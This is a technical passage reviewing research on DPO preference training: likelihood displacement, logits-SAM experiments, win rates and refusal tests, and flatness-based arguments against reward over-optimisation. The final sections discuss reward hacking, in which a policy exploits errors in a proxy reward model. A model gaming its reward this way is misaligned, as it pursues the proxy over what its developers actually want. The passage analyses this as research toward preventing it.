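For example, suppose a model completes "The car is" with "red" (probability 0.70), "green" (0.20) or "blue" (0.10), and training pushes down "green" with $s = 1$. The logits change by $+0.70$, $-0.80$ and $+0.10$. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its change gives 1.410, 0.090 and 0.111, and dividing these by their total, 1.610, gives new probabilities of 0.876, 0.056 and 0.069. "Blue" loses almost a third of its probability, although it was not the rejected answer, because the logit of "red" rose seven times as much as its own.

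Ren and Sutherland prove that, for any starting probabilities, the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. The example shows why. After dividing by the total, a token gains probability only if its growth factor is above the average, and the rejected token has the smallest factor while the most likely other token has the largest.

The remaining tokens may go either way. For a small step, the probability of any token $i$ other than $k$ changes by

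$$\Delta p_i \approx s\,p_i\,(p_i - c), \qquad c = \sum_j p_j^2 - p_k,$$

so a token gains only if its probability exceeds the threshold $c$. In the example $c$ is $0.54 - 0.20 = 0.34$, which "red" exceeds and "blue" does not.

The trends that Ren and Sutherland describe follow from this threshold. If the model spreads its probability evenly, $c$ is zero and all the other tokens gain probability. If a few tokens hold most of the probability, the sum of squares is large and nearly every token except the most likely one loses probability. The threshold also rises as the rejected token becomes less likely. Pushing down "red" itself makes $c$ negative, and a step of $s=1$ then gives probabilities of 0.594, 0.280 and 0.127, so "green" and "blue" both gain.

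Ren and Sutherland illustrate the extreme case with a simulated classifier of 50 classes. When they pushed down a class whose probability was already about 0.00001, the most likely class gained a great deal of probability and every other class became less likely, including three that had been fairly likely. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and usually gives most of the probability to a few of them.

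The source of the preference data therefore matters. Developers often train on a fixed dataset of answers written by people or other models, and the model being trained may assign both answers in a pair a low probability. If the model generates the answers itself, the rejected ones are more likely at the start of training, so the squeeze should be weaker. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is one reason, though not the only one, that DPO tends to work better on a model's own answers.

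The residual does not shrink as the rejected answer becomes unlikely, since its entry for the rejected token is $p_k - 1$, which is largest in size when $p_k$ is near zero. DPO does reduce the gradient through a weight that multiplies both halves of it, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin, but this weight falls slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, it reaches 1% of its maximum only at a margin of 4.6, when the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about $10^{20}$ relative to the reference model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, likewise connects squeezing with rejected answers that are easy to recognise as bad, for which this weight often fails to suppress the gradient.

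### Where the probability goes in language models

To see whether language models behave like the simple classifier, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to unrelated questions, and scrambled sentences. DPO eventually made all of these less likely, although in some models the preferred answer became more likely at first. The log-probability of paraphrases of the preferred answers fell more slowly than that of paraphrases of the rejected ones, so the models were still learning the intended distinction.

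The missing probability had gone to the model's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For comparison, supervised training raised the log-probability of the preferred answers from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens need not form a good or even coherent answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration explains why models trained with DPO for too long sometimes repeat the same phrases.

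As predicted, the probabilities also fell faster once DPO began when the supervised training before it had been longer. Longer supervised training makes the model more certain and the rejected answers less likely.

An intervention gives better evidence than these curves because it changes the supposed cause. Ren and Sutherland gave a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters supervised training on the *rejected* answers as well as the preferred ones, and then ran ordinary DPO. The extra training meant that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely when DPO started to lower their probability. As predicted, the probabilities of other answers fell more slowly than in the standard procedure, and the model's most likely tokens ended with less probability.

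The answers improved too. Before DPO, the model with the extra training won 47% of comparisons with the standard model. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% when GPT-3.5 Turbo judged and 60% when Claude 3 Haiku judged. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%. But adding the rejected answers also doubled the supervised training data, so weaker squeezing may not explain the whole gain.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends this analysis from DPO to GRPO, in which the language model generates its own answers. It uses the simplified model to derive a score that identifies harmful tokens before an update.

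### How curvature enters

Luo and colleagues keep Ren and Sutherland's simplification, in which a fixed vector of features $\phi$ represents the text so far and training changes only the matrix $W$ that turns features into logits, $z = W\phi$. They derive in three stages how a SAM step changes the residual.

The gradient with respect to $W$ is $g\phi^{\top}$, whose length is $|g|\sqrt{\mu}$ with $\mu = |\phi|^2$. When SAM moves $W$ a distance $\rho$ along this gradient, the logits move by $\tilde\rho\,g$, where

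$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\rho\sqrt{\mu}}{|g|}.$$

The logit Hessian, $H = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, gives the change in the residual for a small change in the logits. At the perturbed point the residual is therefore about $g + \tilde\rho Hg$. SAM uses this in its update, so the logits change by

$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\mu\,(g + \tilde\rho Hg).$$

Multiplying by $H$ again gives the effect of that update on the residual:

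$$g_{\text{new}} \approx \big(I - \eta\mu H - \eta\mu\tilde\rho H^2\big)\,g.$$

Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, one step thus multiplies the residual by

$$1 - \eta\mu\,(\lambda + \tilde\rho\lambda^2).$$

Setting $\tilde\rho = 0$ gives plain gradient descent. Luo and colleagues prove that the error in this approximation is at most of order $\eta^2$ if $\rho$ is no larger than a constant times $\sqrt{|\eta|}$. In their analysis, a positive learning rate $\eta$ represents the pull towards a preferred answer, and a negative one the push away from a rejected answer.

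In the car example, $H$ has eigenvalues of 0.334, 0.126 and 0. The zero arises because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The eigenvector for 0.334 is proportional to $(1, -0.78, -0.22)$. Moving along it raises "red" and lowers both "green" and "blue", so the squeeze occurs along the direction of highest curvature. About 90% of the residual's squared length lies along this direction. The multipliers for a step with $|\eta\mu| = 1$ are as follows.

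| Update on "green" | Multiplier where $\lambda = 0.334$ | Multiplier where $\lambda = 0.126$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pull up, plain descent | 0.666 | 0.874 |
| Pull up, SAM with $\tilde\rho = 0.5$ | 0.610 | 0.867 |
| Push down, plain descent | 1.334 | 1.126 |
| Push down, SAM with $\tilde\rho = 0.5$ | 1.390 | 1.133 |
| Push down, SAM with $\tilde\rho = -0.5$ | 1.278 | 1.118 |

When training pushes "green" up, the residual shrinks as the prediction approaches the label. It shrinks fastest in the steep direction, and SAM with a positive radius speeds up the shrinking. When training pushes "green" down, the residual grows, again fastest in the steep direction. A positive radius worsens this growth, and a negative radius slows it.

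For the push on "green", the correction $Hg$ is $(0.252, -0.228, -0.024)$. With $\tilde\rho = -0.5$, the logits change by $(0.574, -0.686, 0.112)$, and the new probabilities are 0.854 for "red", 0.069 for "green" and 0.077 for "blue". "Red" gains less than under plain descent, and "green" and "blue" lose less. With $\tilde\rho = +0.5$, the probabilities are 0.894, 0.045 and 0.061, so the squeeze is stronger. The step in this example is larger than the theorem allows, so it illustrates only the direction of the effect.

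Luo and colleagues' theorem about probabilities covers one sufficiently small step in which the radius $\rho$ has the same sign as the learning rate $\eta$ and its magnitude is a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{|\eta|}$. After such a step, the most likely token other than $k$ has no more probability than it would after plain gradient descent. Under additional conditions, token $k$ has at least as much probability as it would after plain descent. When $k$ is a rejected token, SAM therefore slows both the rise of the most likely other token and the fall of $k$. In practice, the radius and the learning rate should have the same sign.

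### Why a single positive radius serves in practice

Taken literally, the sign rule would require different radii for preferred and rejected answers. DPO software can use the same positive radius for both because it uses a single positive learning rate and puts the minus sign for rejected answers into the loss. Reversing the sign of the loss also reverses the uphill direction, so a positive radius on the reversed loss produces the same move as a negative radius on $-\log p_k$. Luo and colleagues show that the resulting updates are identical.

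SAM takes its gradient at an uphill point, where the DPO loss is higher because the preferred answer is less likely and the rejected answer is more likely. This strengthens the upward pull on the logits of preferred tokens and weakens the downward push on those of rejected tokens. For example, if "green" has probability 0.20, the pull or push on its logit is $1 - 0.20 = 0.80$. If "green" is preferred, its probability at an uphill point with $\tilde\rho = 0.5$ is 0.11, and the pull rises to 0.89. If it is rejected, its probability at the uphill point is 0.34, and the push falls to 0.66.

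This seems to conflict with the results from pretraining. When the features are fixed, SAM can act only through the model's probabilities. Singh and colleagues removed this logit path because it rewarded overconfidence. Their concern still applies to the pull on preferred answers, where SAM makes the model approach certainty faster. But DPO also has rejected answers, which pretraining lacks, and the same path weakens the push against them. This may be why a form of SAM that did poorly in pretraining could help in DPO.

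### How much a smaller step would do

If SAM works by weakening the push, a smaller step might have the same effect with less computation. In the car example, plain gradient descent with a step of 0.84 instead of 1 gives nearly the same result as SAM.

| Update pushing down "green" | "Red" | "Green" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Plain descent, step 1 | 0.876 | 0.056 | 0.069 |
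| SAM, step 1, $\tilde\rho = -0.5$ | 0.854 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Plain descent, step 0.84 | 0.857 | 0.069 | 0.074 |

The smaller step reproduces about seven-eighths of SAM's restraint on "red" and about two-thirds of its protection for "blue". SAM multiplies the steep part of the push by 0.83 and the gentle part by 0.94, but most of the push is in the steep direction, so multiplying all of it by 0.84 has a similar effect. Most of the damping in this example can therefore be achieved without information about curvature.

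A lower learning rate is an imperfect substitute for SAM because it would weaken the pull on preferred answers too. In the example, SAM multiplies the two parts of the pull by 1.17 and 1.06. A closer comparison would be ordinary DPO with a somewhat larger weight on the preferred term and a smaller one on the rejected term. If that worked as well as SAM, the benefit would come from rebalancing the two terms, not from flatness. Luo and colleagues' theorem compares SAM with plain descent at the same learning rate, so it can't show whether rebalancing explains the benefit.

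### What the theory leaves out

Luo and colleagues' result about token $k$ requires nearly all the probability to be on two tokens, $k$ and the most likely alternative. Working through their inequality shows that it can hold only if all other tokens together have less than about 0.9%. If the rejected token has 1% of the pair's probability, the limit for the others drops to about 0.08%. The condition is hardest to meet when the rejected token is very unlikely, which is when squeezing is worst. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The car example violates it because "blue" has 10% of the probability, yet the probability of "green" still falls less under SAM.

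More importantly, the theorem for rejected tokens does not guarantee that SAM protects the preferred answer when training pushes down a rejected token. A preferred token in the same position is a bystander, like "blue", and neither inequality covers it unless it is the model's most likely token.

The analysis also treats the pull and the push separately, whereas DPO applies them together. Suppose "blue" is preferred and "green" is rejected at the same position. The softmax parts of the two gradients cancel, so a step of 1 raises the logit of "blue" by 1, lowers that of "green" by 1 and leaves that of "red" unchanged. The probabilities become 0.670 for "red", 0.070 for "green" and 0.260 for "blue", so there is no squeeze. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts of the two answers are dissimilar, which can happen once the answers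 have diverged and the model is predicting each next word from different text.

The fixed-feature model cannot explain every case of displacement either. It implies that when both answers to the same prompt are single words, a DPO step always makes the preferred word more likely. But in Razin and colleagues' experiment with "No" and "Never", the preferred word became much less likely. They attributed the fall to changes in the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which the fixed-feature model assumes is constant. The theory gives no reason to expect SAM to prevent such falls.

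Finally, the theory omits the logistic weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ that the two terms share. The margin is smaller at SAM's uphill point, so this weight is larger there and strengthens both the push and the pull. Suppose one preferred and one rejected token appear in different contexts, each with the probability of "green", and $\beta = 0.1$. The uphill move with $\tilde\rho = 0.5$ lowers the margin by about 0.11, which raises the weight by 6% if the margin was zero and by up to 12% if it was large. This offsets part of the 17% cut in the push. The offset could be larger in a longer answer, where changes at many tokens contribute to the margin. When the two tokens compete in the same position, SAM's only effect in the fixed-feature model is to increase the weight, which only makes the step bigger.

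### The toy experiment and the probability curves

Luo and colleagues first tested their predictions on a toy problem with 1,000-dimensional inputs and three classes. They trained for ten passes with class 0 as the label, to imitate supervised fine-tuning, and then switched the label to class 1 with a negative learning rate. Under plain descent, the residual grew quickly along both eigenvectors, and classes 1 and 2 lost probability to class 0. SAM made this worse with a positive radius and suppressed it with a negative one. The experiment shows that the predicted effect can persist over many steps, although the theorem covers only one. Because the setup imitates the theory's assumptions, it provides little evidence about language models.

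They fine-tuned two real models with and without SAM, GPT-2 on WebGPT Comparisons (a dataset of paired answers to questions) and Pythia-2.8B on the Reddit summarisation data. They tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred answers, the rejected answers and the model's most confident responses. In both models, SAM raised the probability of the preferred answers, slowed the fall in probability of the rejected ones and stopped the most confident responses from becoming more likely.

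All three changes agree with the theory, and they occurred in models whose features were free to change. This is evidence that SAM can reduce likelihood displacement in practice. It is weaker evidence for the role of curvature, because a DPO loss that raises preferred answers more strongly and lowers rejected answers more weakly should move all three curves in the same directions. The slower fall in the probability of rejected answers is also a drawback, since DPO is partly meant to lower it. The curves don't show whether this trade-off improves the answers, which Luo and colleagues tested with win rates and refusal rates.

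## Logits-SAM applied to DPO: the experiments

Luo and colleagues tested whether sharpness-aware training improves a model's answers. They used logits-SAM, which perturbs only the output layer's weights, in the direction that increases the loss. It raised scores on all the benchmarks they reported, with DPO and with two related losses. But some of the gains are small, and they depend on choosing the right perturbation radius $\rho$.

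### How a training step works

The output layer of a language model is a matrix $W$. For each position $t$ in an answer, the layers below produce a vector $h_t$, called the hidden state, and the logits for the next token are $Wh_t$. Ordinary SAM needs the gradient for every parameter before it can move uphill, but logits-SAM needs only the gradient with respect to $W$. For a single preference pair this is

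$$G = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t\in y_w} g_t h_t^{\top} - \sum_{t\in y_l} g_t h_t^{\top}\right],$$

where $g_t$ is the residual at position $t$ (the predicted probabilities minus the label) and $m$ is the reward margin. A forward pass supplies everything in this formula, so there is no need to send gradients back through the lower layers at this stage.

A training step runs as follows:

1. Run the model forward on a batch of pairs, keep the hidden states and compute the DPO loss.
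2. Compute $G$ for the batch.
3. Set the perturbation to $E = \rho\,G/|G|$.
4. Multiply the stored hidden states by $W+E$ instead of $W$, and compute the DPO loss again from the new logits.
5. Backpropagate the second loss through the whole model, and use the resulting gradients to update the original parameters.

The uphill step leaves the lower layers unchanged, but the method still changes their gradients, which are computed from the residuals at the perturbed point and backpropagated through $W+E$.

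### Cost

Logits-SAM adds two multiplications with a matrix the size of $W$, one to compute $G$ and one to recompute the logits. The output layer holds 4.64% of the trainable parameters in Pythia-2.8B and 1.81% in Mistral-7B. An ordinary DPO step takes about as much compute as four forward passes: one for the trained model's forward pass, about two for its backward pass, and one for the reference model. For Pythia-2.8B, the two extra multiplications should therefore add about 2.3%. Luo and colleagues measured 2 to 3% more training time on two A100 GPUs, with almost no extra memory.

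Full SAM ran out of memory on the same machines, even with a batch size of 1. It stores a perturbation for every parameter, which takes more than 10 GB for a model of this size. It failed partly because each GPU held a complete copy of the model. Splitting the model across GPUs, as in the Mistral-7B runs, would have eased the problem. The benchmark results therefore include no comparison between logits-SAM and full SAM. The earlier probability curves for Pythia-2.8B, which the paper labels "SAM", presumably come from logits-SAM too.

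### Win rates

Luo and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, which records people's choices between chatbot replies, and on TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation data. GPT-5-mini then compared the model's answers with those of the supervised model and with the preferred answers in the dataset. Luo and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers with AI ratings, and tested it on three benchmarks of open-ended instructions. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, Arena-Hard has 500 difficult ones, and MT-Bench has 80 conversations scored from 1 to 10. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4.1 judged those on the other two.

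Besides DPO, the experiments included two losses without a reference model. SLiC-HF stops widening the gap in log-probability between the two answers once the preferred one leads by a set amount. CPO keeps DPO's logistic form. Both add a supervised term, $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. Each cell below gives the score without and then with logits-SAM. The HH and TL;DR columns are win rates against the dataset's preferred answers, and the AlpacaEval 2 column corrects for answer length.

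| Loss | HH (%) | TL;DR (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.35 → 60.51 | 34.78 → 36.57 | 13.08 → 13.90 | 19.0 → 23.1 | 5.49 → 5.79 |
| SLiC-HF | 54.72 → 62.21 | 31.36 → 32.80 | 8.92 → 10.63 | 19.1 → 21.1 | 5.05 → 5.22 |
| CPO | 58.19 → 59.90 | 39.38 → 45.41 | 8.97 → 13.32 | 19.2 → 21.4 | 5.22 → 5.49 |

Win rates against the supervised model also rose in every case. For DPO, they rose from 70.52% to 72.28% on HH and from 84.21% to 89.58% on TL;DR. AI judges can score longer answers higher even when they are no better, but length does not seem to explain the AlpacaEval 2 result, since DPO's score rose by similar amounts with and without the length correction. The HH and TL;DR win rates are not corrected for length.

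The tables include no error bars or information about repeated runs. Treating each prompt as an independent win or loss gives a rough standard error for the difference of about 2.6 points for DPO on Arena-Hard and 1.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, so chance could plausibly produce its gains of 4.1 and 0.8 points. CPO's gain of 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, with a standard error of 1.6, is less likely to be due to chance. The true errors from the choice of prompts are probably somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same prompts, but variation between training runs adds further error.

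The results for SLiC-HF and CPO also bear on why logits-SAM helps. When Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT to refuse unsafe requests, ordinary DPO lowered the mean log-probability of the preferred answers by 59 nats, while DPO with an added supervised term raised it by 20. SLiC-HF and CPO include such a term, so models trained with them should suffer less likelihood displacement than models trained with DPO. If logits-SAM worked mainly by preventing displacement, it should therefore help them less. But their gains were about as large as DPO's and included some of the largest in the table, so part of the benefit may well have another source.

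### Sensitivity to the radius

Luo and colleagues also varied $\rho$ for DPO on Pythia-2.8B. The entries are win rates in per cent.

| $\rho$ | HH, against supervised model | HH, against preferred answers | TL;DR, against supervised model | TL;DR, against preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 70.52 | 56.35 | 84.21 | 34.78 |
| 0.00001 | 69.47 | 58.27 | 87.79 | 33.97 |
| 0.0001 | 72.28 | 60.51 | 89.58 | 36.57 |
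| 0.001 | 68.49 | 59.52 | 84.25 | 29.93 |
| 0.01 | 65.49 | 56.31 | 81.56 | 29.31 |

Only $\rho = 0.0001$ improved all four win rates, and the DPO results for Pythia-2.8B given above use this value. At 0.001, the win rate against the preferred TL;DR summaries was 4.9 points lower than with ordinary DPO, more than the 1.8 points gained at the best radius. The chosen radius also varied with the loss and the model. It was 0.001 for SLiC-HF on Pythia-2.8B and 0.00001 for DPO on Mistral-7B, so anyone adopting the method would have to tune the radius again.

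Searching over radii gives logits-SAM an advantage. For the main results, logits-SAM was tried with three radii, from 0.00001 to 0.001, and the paper describes no separate validation set for choosing among them. If logits-SAM had no effect and training runs differed only by chance, the best of three runs would still beat a single ordinary run three times in four. It would do so for all nine combinations of loss and training data at most 7.5% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could account for a good part of any single gain.

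The ordinary runs had no comparable search over learning rates. Luo and colleagues tuned the settings specific to SLiC-HF and CPO, but took DPO's $\beta$ and the learning rates from earlier work. They used the same values with logits-SAM, so only the use of logits-SAM differs between the two runs. But in the simplified theory, a somewhat smaller step can imitate much of SAM's damping, so the important comparison is with ordinary DPO at its own best learning rate, which the paper doesn't include.

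The useful radii are also small. In the earlier example of pushing down "green", SAM with $\tilde\rho = 0.5$ moved the logits by a distance of 0.53. Moving $W$ by $\rho$ can change the logits at one position by at most $\rho|h_t|$, so with $\rho = 0.0001$ the hidden state would need a length of more than 5,000 to match that. Pythia-2.8B's hidden states have 2,560 components and a length of about 51 after normalisation, before the model applies its learned scaling. So logits-SAM probably weakens the push at any one token far less than in the example. Small changes at many tokens add up in the reward margin, however, so the perturbation may act mostly through the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which the theory leaves out.

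An independent replication would help settle whether such small perturbations produce the reported gains. Luo and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 and released their code, but no replication seems to have appeared yet. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes another sharpness-aware method for preference training, Sharpness-aware Preference Optimization (ShaPO). ShaPO controls sharpness selectively and is aimed at safety, so its results are not a test of logits-SAM.

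### Overfitting, over-optimisation and drift

The most direct evidence about overfitting comes from Mistral-7B's loss on UltraFeedback. With all three radii, the training loss stayed close to that of ordinary DPO, while the loss on held-out pairs was lower and the model ranked more of those pairs correctly, as one would expect from a method that reduces overfitting. The similar training loss also counts somewhat against the idea that logits-SAM merely trains more gently, because a model that had learned less would normally have a higher training loss. However, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that neither the DPO loss nor ranking accuracy had much relation to win rates, so the lower held-out loss may not explain the better answers.

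The final model was also slightly flatter. The trace of the Hessian fell from 13,370 to 11,860 (about 11%), and the trace with respect to the logits alone fell from 273 to 259 (about 5%). These measurements come from one pair of models, and a larger fall in the trace did not help SAM in Singh and colleagues' pretraining experiments. The overconfidence problem they identified could also affect the second trace.

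The experiments provide much less evidence about over-optimisation. The win rates cover only the finished models, and detecting over-optimisation would require judging answers from successive checkpoints. A higher final win rate could mean that quality peaked later or at a higher level, or that the run happened to end closer to its peak.

Luo and colleagues do not report the KL divergence from the reference model, so it is hard to rule out that logits-SAM helps by limiting drift. If it slows the fall in the probability of rejected answers, it may also leave the model closer to its starting point after the same number of steps. Ordinary DPO might then do as well with a larger $\beta$ or an earlier stop. Plotting win rate against KL for both methods over several values of $\beta$ would show whether logits-SAM has a higher win rate at the same KL.

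### The refusal test

Luo and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Razin and colleagues found that DPO made models refuse fewer unsafe requests. They used Gemma-2B-IT and unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark.

The test set has only 65 prompts. Razin and colleagues started with 450, removed 15 and used 370 of the rest (85%) for training. The refusal rates in the replication correspond to whole numbers of prompts in sets of these sizes, so the refusal counts can be recovered from them.

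| Model | Refusals on 370 training prompts | Refusals on 65 test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 298 (80.5%) | 47 (72.3%) |
| DPO | 285 (77.0%) | 46 (70.8%) |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 301 (81.4%) | 49 (75.4%) |
| DPO on CHES-filtered data | 313 (84.6%) | 51 (78.5%) |
| DPO with logits-SAM on CHES-filtered data | 345 (93.2%) | 57 (87.7%) |

On the test prompts, DPO reduced the number of refusals by one, and adding logits-SAM increased it by three. Differences this small could easily come from randomness in generating the answers. The differences are somewhat clearer on the training prompts, where DPO reduced the number of refusals by 13 and adding logits-SAM increased it by 16.

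The result for logits-SAM combined with CHES filtering, which removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement, looks more convincing. The combination produced 32 more refusals on the training prompts and six more on the test prompts than filtering alone. The training difference is nearly four times its standard error, again treating prompts as independent. Logits-SAM helped most after filtering, which would be odd if it worked mainly by preventing displacement, because filtering should leave less displacement to prevent.

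Ordinary DPO also did far less damage here than in the original experiment, where refusals on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The most likely reason is the lower learning rate. Razin and colleagues used the largest one that trained stably, 0.000005, and Luo and colleagues used a fifth of that. The two experiments also differ in batch size and optimiser, so the effect of the learning rate can't be isolated. Still, the gentler training settings apparently prevented most of the harm even without logits-SAM. They may also explain why filtering worked when Luo and colleagues removed only half of the pairs, although Razin and colleagues had found that it stopped working once they kept more than 15%. Nobody has yet shown that logits-SAM can prevent the severe failure seen in the original experiment.

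Refusal rates are an incomplete measure of safety training, since a model that refused every request would score 100%. They are also a poor measure of likelihood displacement. When Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT on their filtered data, it refused more unsafe requests than before, but the mean log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 46 nats, compared with 59 on the full data. The lost probability presumably moved to other refusals. Luo and colleagues give no log-probabilities for their version of the test, so it is unclear whether the extra refusals under logits-SAM came with a smaller fall in the preferred answers' probability.

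## Reference resets: flat optima and the accuracy of the reward model

Logits-SAM flattens a loss computed on a fixed set of preference pairs. In RLHF, a reward model scores the language model's own answers, so the main danger is over-optimisation. Ackermann and colleagues argue that flatness helps here because a reward model is more accurate around a flat maximum of its reward than around a sharp one. They first tested this with reference resets, a small change to the KL penalty that they say leads training to flatter maxima. Resets greatly improved three of the four models trained with reinforcement learning on a summarisation task, but had almost no effect on DPO.

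### Replacing an accuracy term with a gradient penalty

Ideally, training would maximise the proxy reward minus a charge for its inaccuracy. Write $\bar r(w)$ for the average proxy reward of answers from a model with parameters $w$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(w)$ for the reward model's BT loss on pairs of those answers. The objective would be

$$\max_w\ \bar r(w) - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(w).$$

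Computing that loss would take fresh judgements of every new version of the model. Ackermann and colleagues therefore substitute a quantity that training produces anyway, the squared length of the reward gradient:

$$\max_w\ \bar r(w) - \gamma\,|\nabla \bar r(w)|^2.$$

The substitution makes sense only if small gradients are associated with an accurate reward model. The argument is that small gradients favour flat maxima in parameter space, that similar answers receive similar rewards at a flat maximum, and that large differences in reward between similar answers must be mistakes.

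### From flat parameters to flat rewards

The connection between gradients and flatness is the least controversial part. The average reward at two nearby parameter settings differs by at most the distance between them times the steepest slope on the line joining them. A penalty on the gradient therefore favours regions where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward. But the gradient at a single point is a poor measure of flatness, because it is zero at the top of every peak, however sharp the peak is. A sharp peak can be detected from the gradient only while training is still moving around near the top, where the slope at distance $d$ from the top is $d$ times the curvature.

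Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, link changes in an agent's parameters to changes in its behaviour. They studied agents that choose continuous actions, such as movements in a plane, and call a maximum flat if the expected reward stays the same under every parameter change up to some size. A parameter change $\epsilon$ shifts the agent's average action by about $J\epsilon$, where $J$ is the Jacobian matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the parameters. So if no small parameter change lowers the reward, neither does any shift in action that such a change can produce.

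To test the idea, Lee and Yoon added SAM to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal past two obstacles separated by a very narrow gap. Trained with plain PPO, it took the shortest path, close to the obstacles, where a slight disturbance could cause a collision. Adding SAM made it keep a safer distance. Lee and Yoon also report that SAM made simulated walking and running robots more robust to disturbed actions, altered dynamics and altered rewards.

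The navigation example involves disturbed actions under a correct reward, whereas over-optimisation arises from an incorrect reward. Lee and Yoon come closest to addressing this when they argue informally that a flat maximum should keep most of its reward if the reward function changes slightly. Others have since extended the approach to language models. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies SAM to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but it aims to reduce "distribution sharpening", a tendency of such training to concentrate probability on answers the model already favoured.

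Ackermann and colleagues loosen Lee and Yoon's definition, so that the reward may fall by up to $\hat L$ when the average answer shifts by up to $D$. They assume that answers are points in a continuous space and that the model's answers scatter around their average by a normally distributed amount $Z$. They also assume that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance. The slope at the average answer is then at most

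$$G = \frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{\kappa D}{2} + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}|Z|.$$

A pair of answers is steep if they lie within distance $\delta$ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. Near the average answer, the slope is too small for steep pairs to exist. At least one answer in a steep pair must therefore lie further than $(K/\delta - G)/\kappa$ from the average answer, so the probability of drawing a steep pair is at most twice the probability that a single answer lies that far away.

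Suppose answers lie on a line, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around their average, and let $\kappa = 10$, $\delta = 0.4$ and $K = 2$. If shifting the average by up to 0.2 lowers the reward by at most 0.1, no more than 1.4% of pairs can be steep. If the shift can lower it by as much as 0.5, the limit is 97%, which is almost no restriction.

This proof depends less on flatness than it seems to. At an exact maximum for a single prompt, the reward averaged over the scatter has zero slope however sharp the peak is, so the first two terms of $G$ are unnecessary and only $\kappa$ and the scatter matter. The proof needs a small slope at the average answer, which is a reason to penalise the gradient whether or not the penalty leads to flat maxima.

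### Steep differences as errors

The last part of the argument requires true reward to change smoothly. Suppose two answers at distance $\delta$ can differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If the reward model's scores for them differ by more than $K$, where $K > L\delta$, the model must be overstating the difference.

To put a number on the error, let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer one answer of a pair and $q$ the probability that the reward model predicts. The excess BT loss, meaning the loss beyond what a perfect reward model would have, is the average KL divergence between these two predictions, which is never less than $2(p-q)^2$. For a steep pair, $p$ lies between $1-\sigma(L\delta)$ and $\sigma(L\delta)$, while $q$ is either above $\sigma(K)$ or below $1-\sigma(K)$. The gap between them is at least $\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)$, and so

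$$\text{excess BT loss} \;\ge\; 2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P,$$

where $P$ is the probability that a pair of answers drawn from the current model is steep.

With $K=2$, $L\delta=0.5$ and $P=0.1$, the two sigmoids are 0.881 and 0.622, a difference of 0.258, and the bound is about 0.013. For comparison, a reward model that guesses at random has a BT loss of 0.693. An exact calculation for the same pairs gives at least 0.022, so the bound is cautious. The bound also can't exceed $P/2$ however extreme the reward differences become, although the real loss can grow without limit.

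The inequality guarantees some error when there are steep pairs, but the reward model can also be inaccurate without them. Even if every premise holds, flat training removes only one source of error.

### How well the premises fit language models

A language model generates sequences of discrete tokens, so its outputs are not normally distributed around an average answer. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to connect their theory to language models. They also acknowledge that the theory needs a distance between texts, and suggest measuring it in the model's hidden space, where closeness might reflect similar meaning.

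Whether true quality is smooth depends on how we measure the distance between answers. "Take this with alcohol" and "Don't take this with alcohol" are nearly identical as strings but very different in quality. A distance based on meaning would put them far apart. But if we define distance so that answers of different quality are always far apart, smoothness becomes true by definition, and we would still have to show that the model's parameters respect that distance. Smoothness is even harder to defend in mathematics, where Ackermann and colleagues concede that one could give a positive true reward only to the single correct answer in the required format, and such a reward is not smooth at all.

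The premise is easier to defend for images than for text. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise attributes reward hacking to sharp reward surfaces, and its method uses gradients from a flattened version of the reward model. A change too small to see can't affect how good an image looks, so if it causes a large jump in reward, that jump is an error. Text has no equally obvious equivalent of an invisible change.

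Not every error forms a sharp peak, either. In Gao and colleagues' example of a proxy that keeps rewarding length, a few more words earn a little more reward, and similar answers get similar scores. Ackermann and colleagues admit that their method could favour a flat but wrong maximum and might then even cause reward hacking, though they have not seen this happen.

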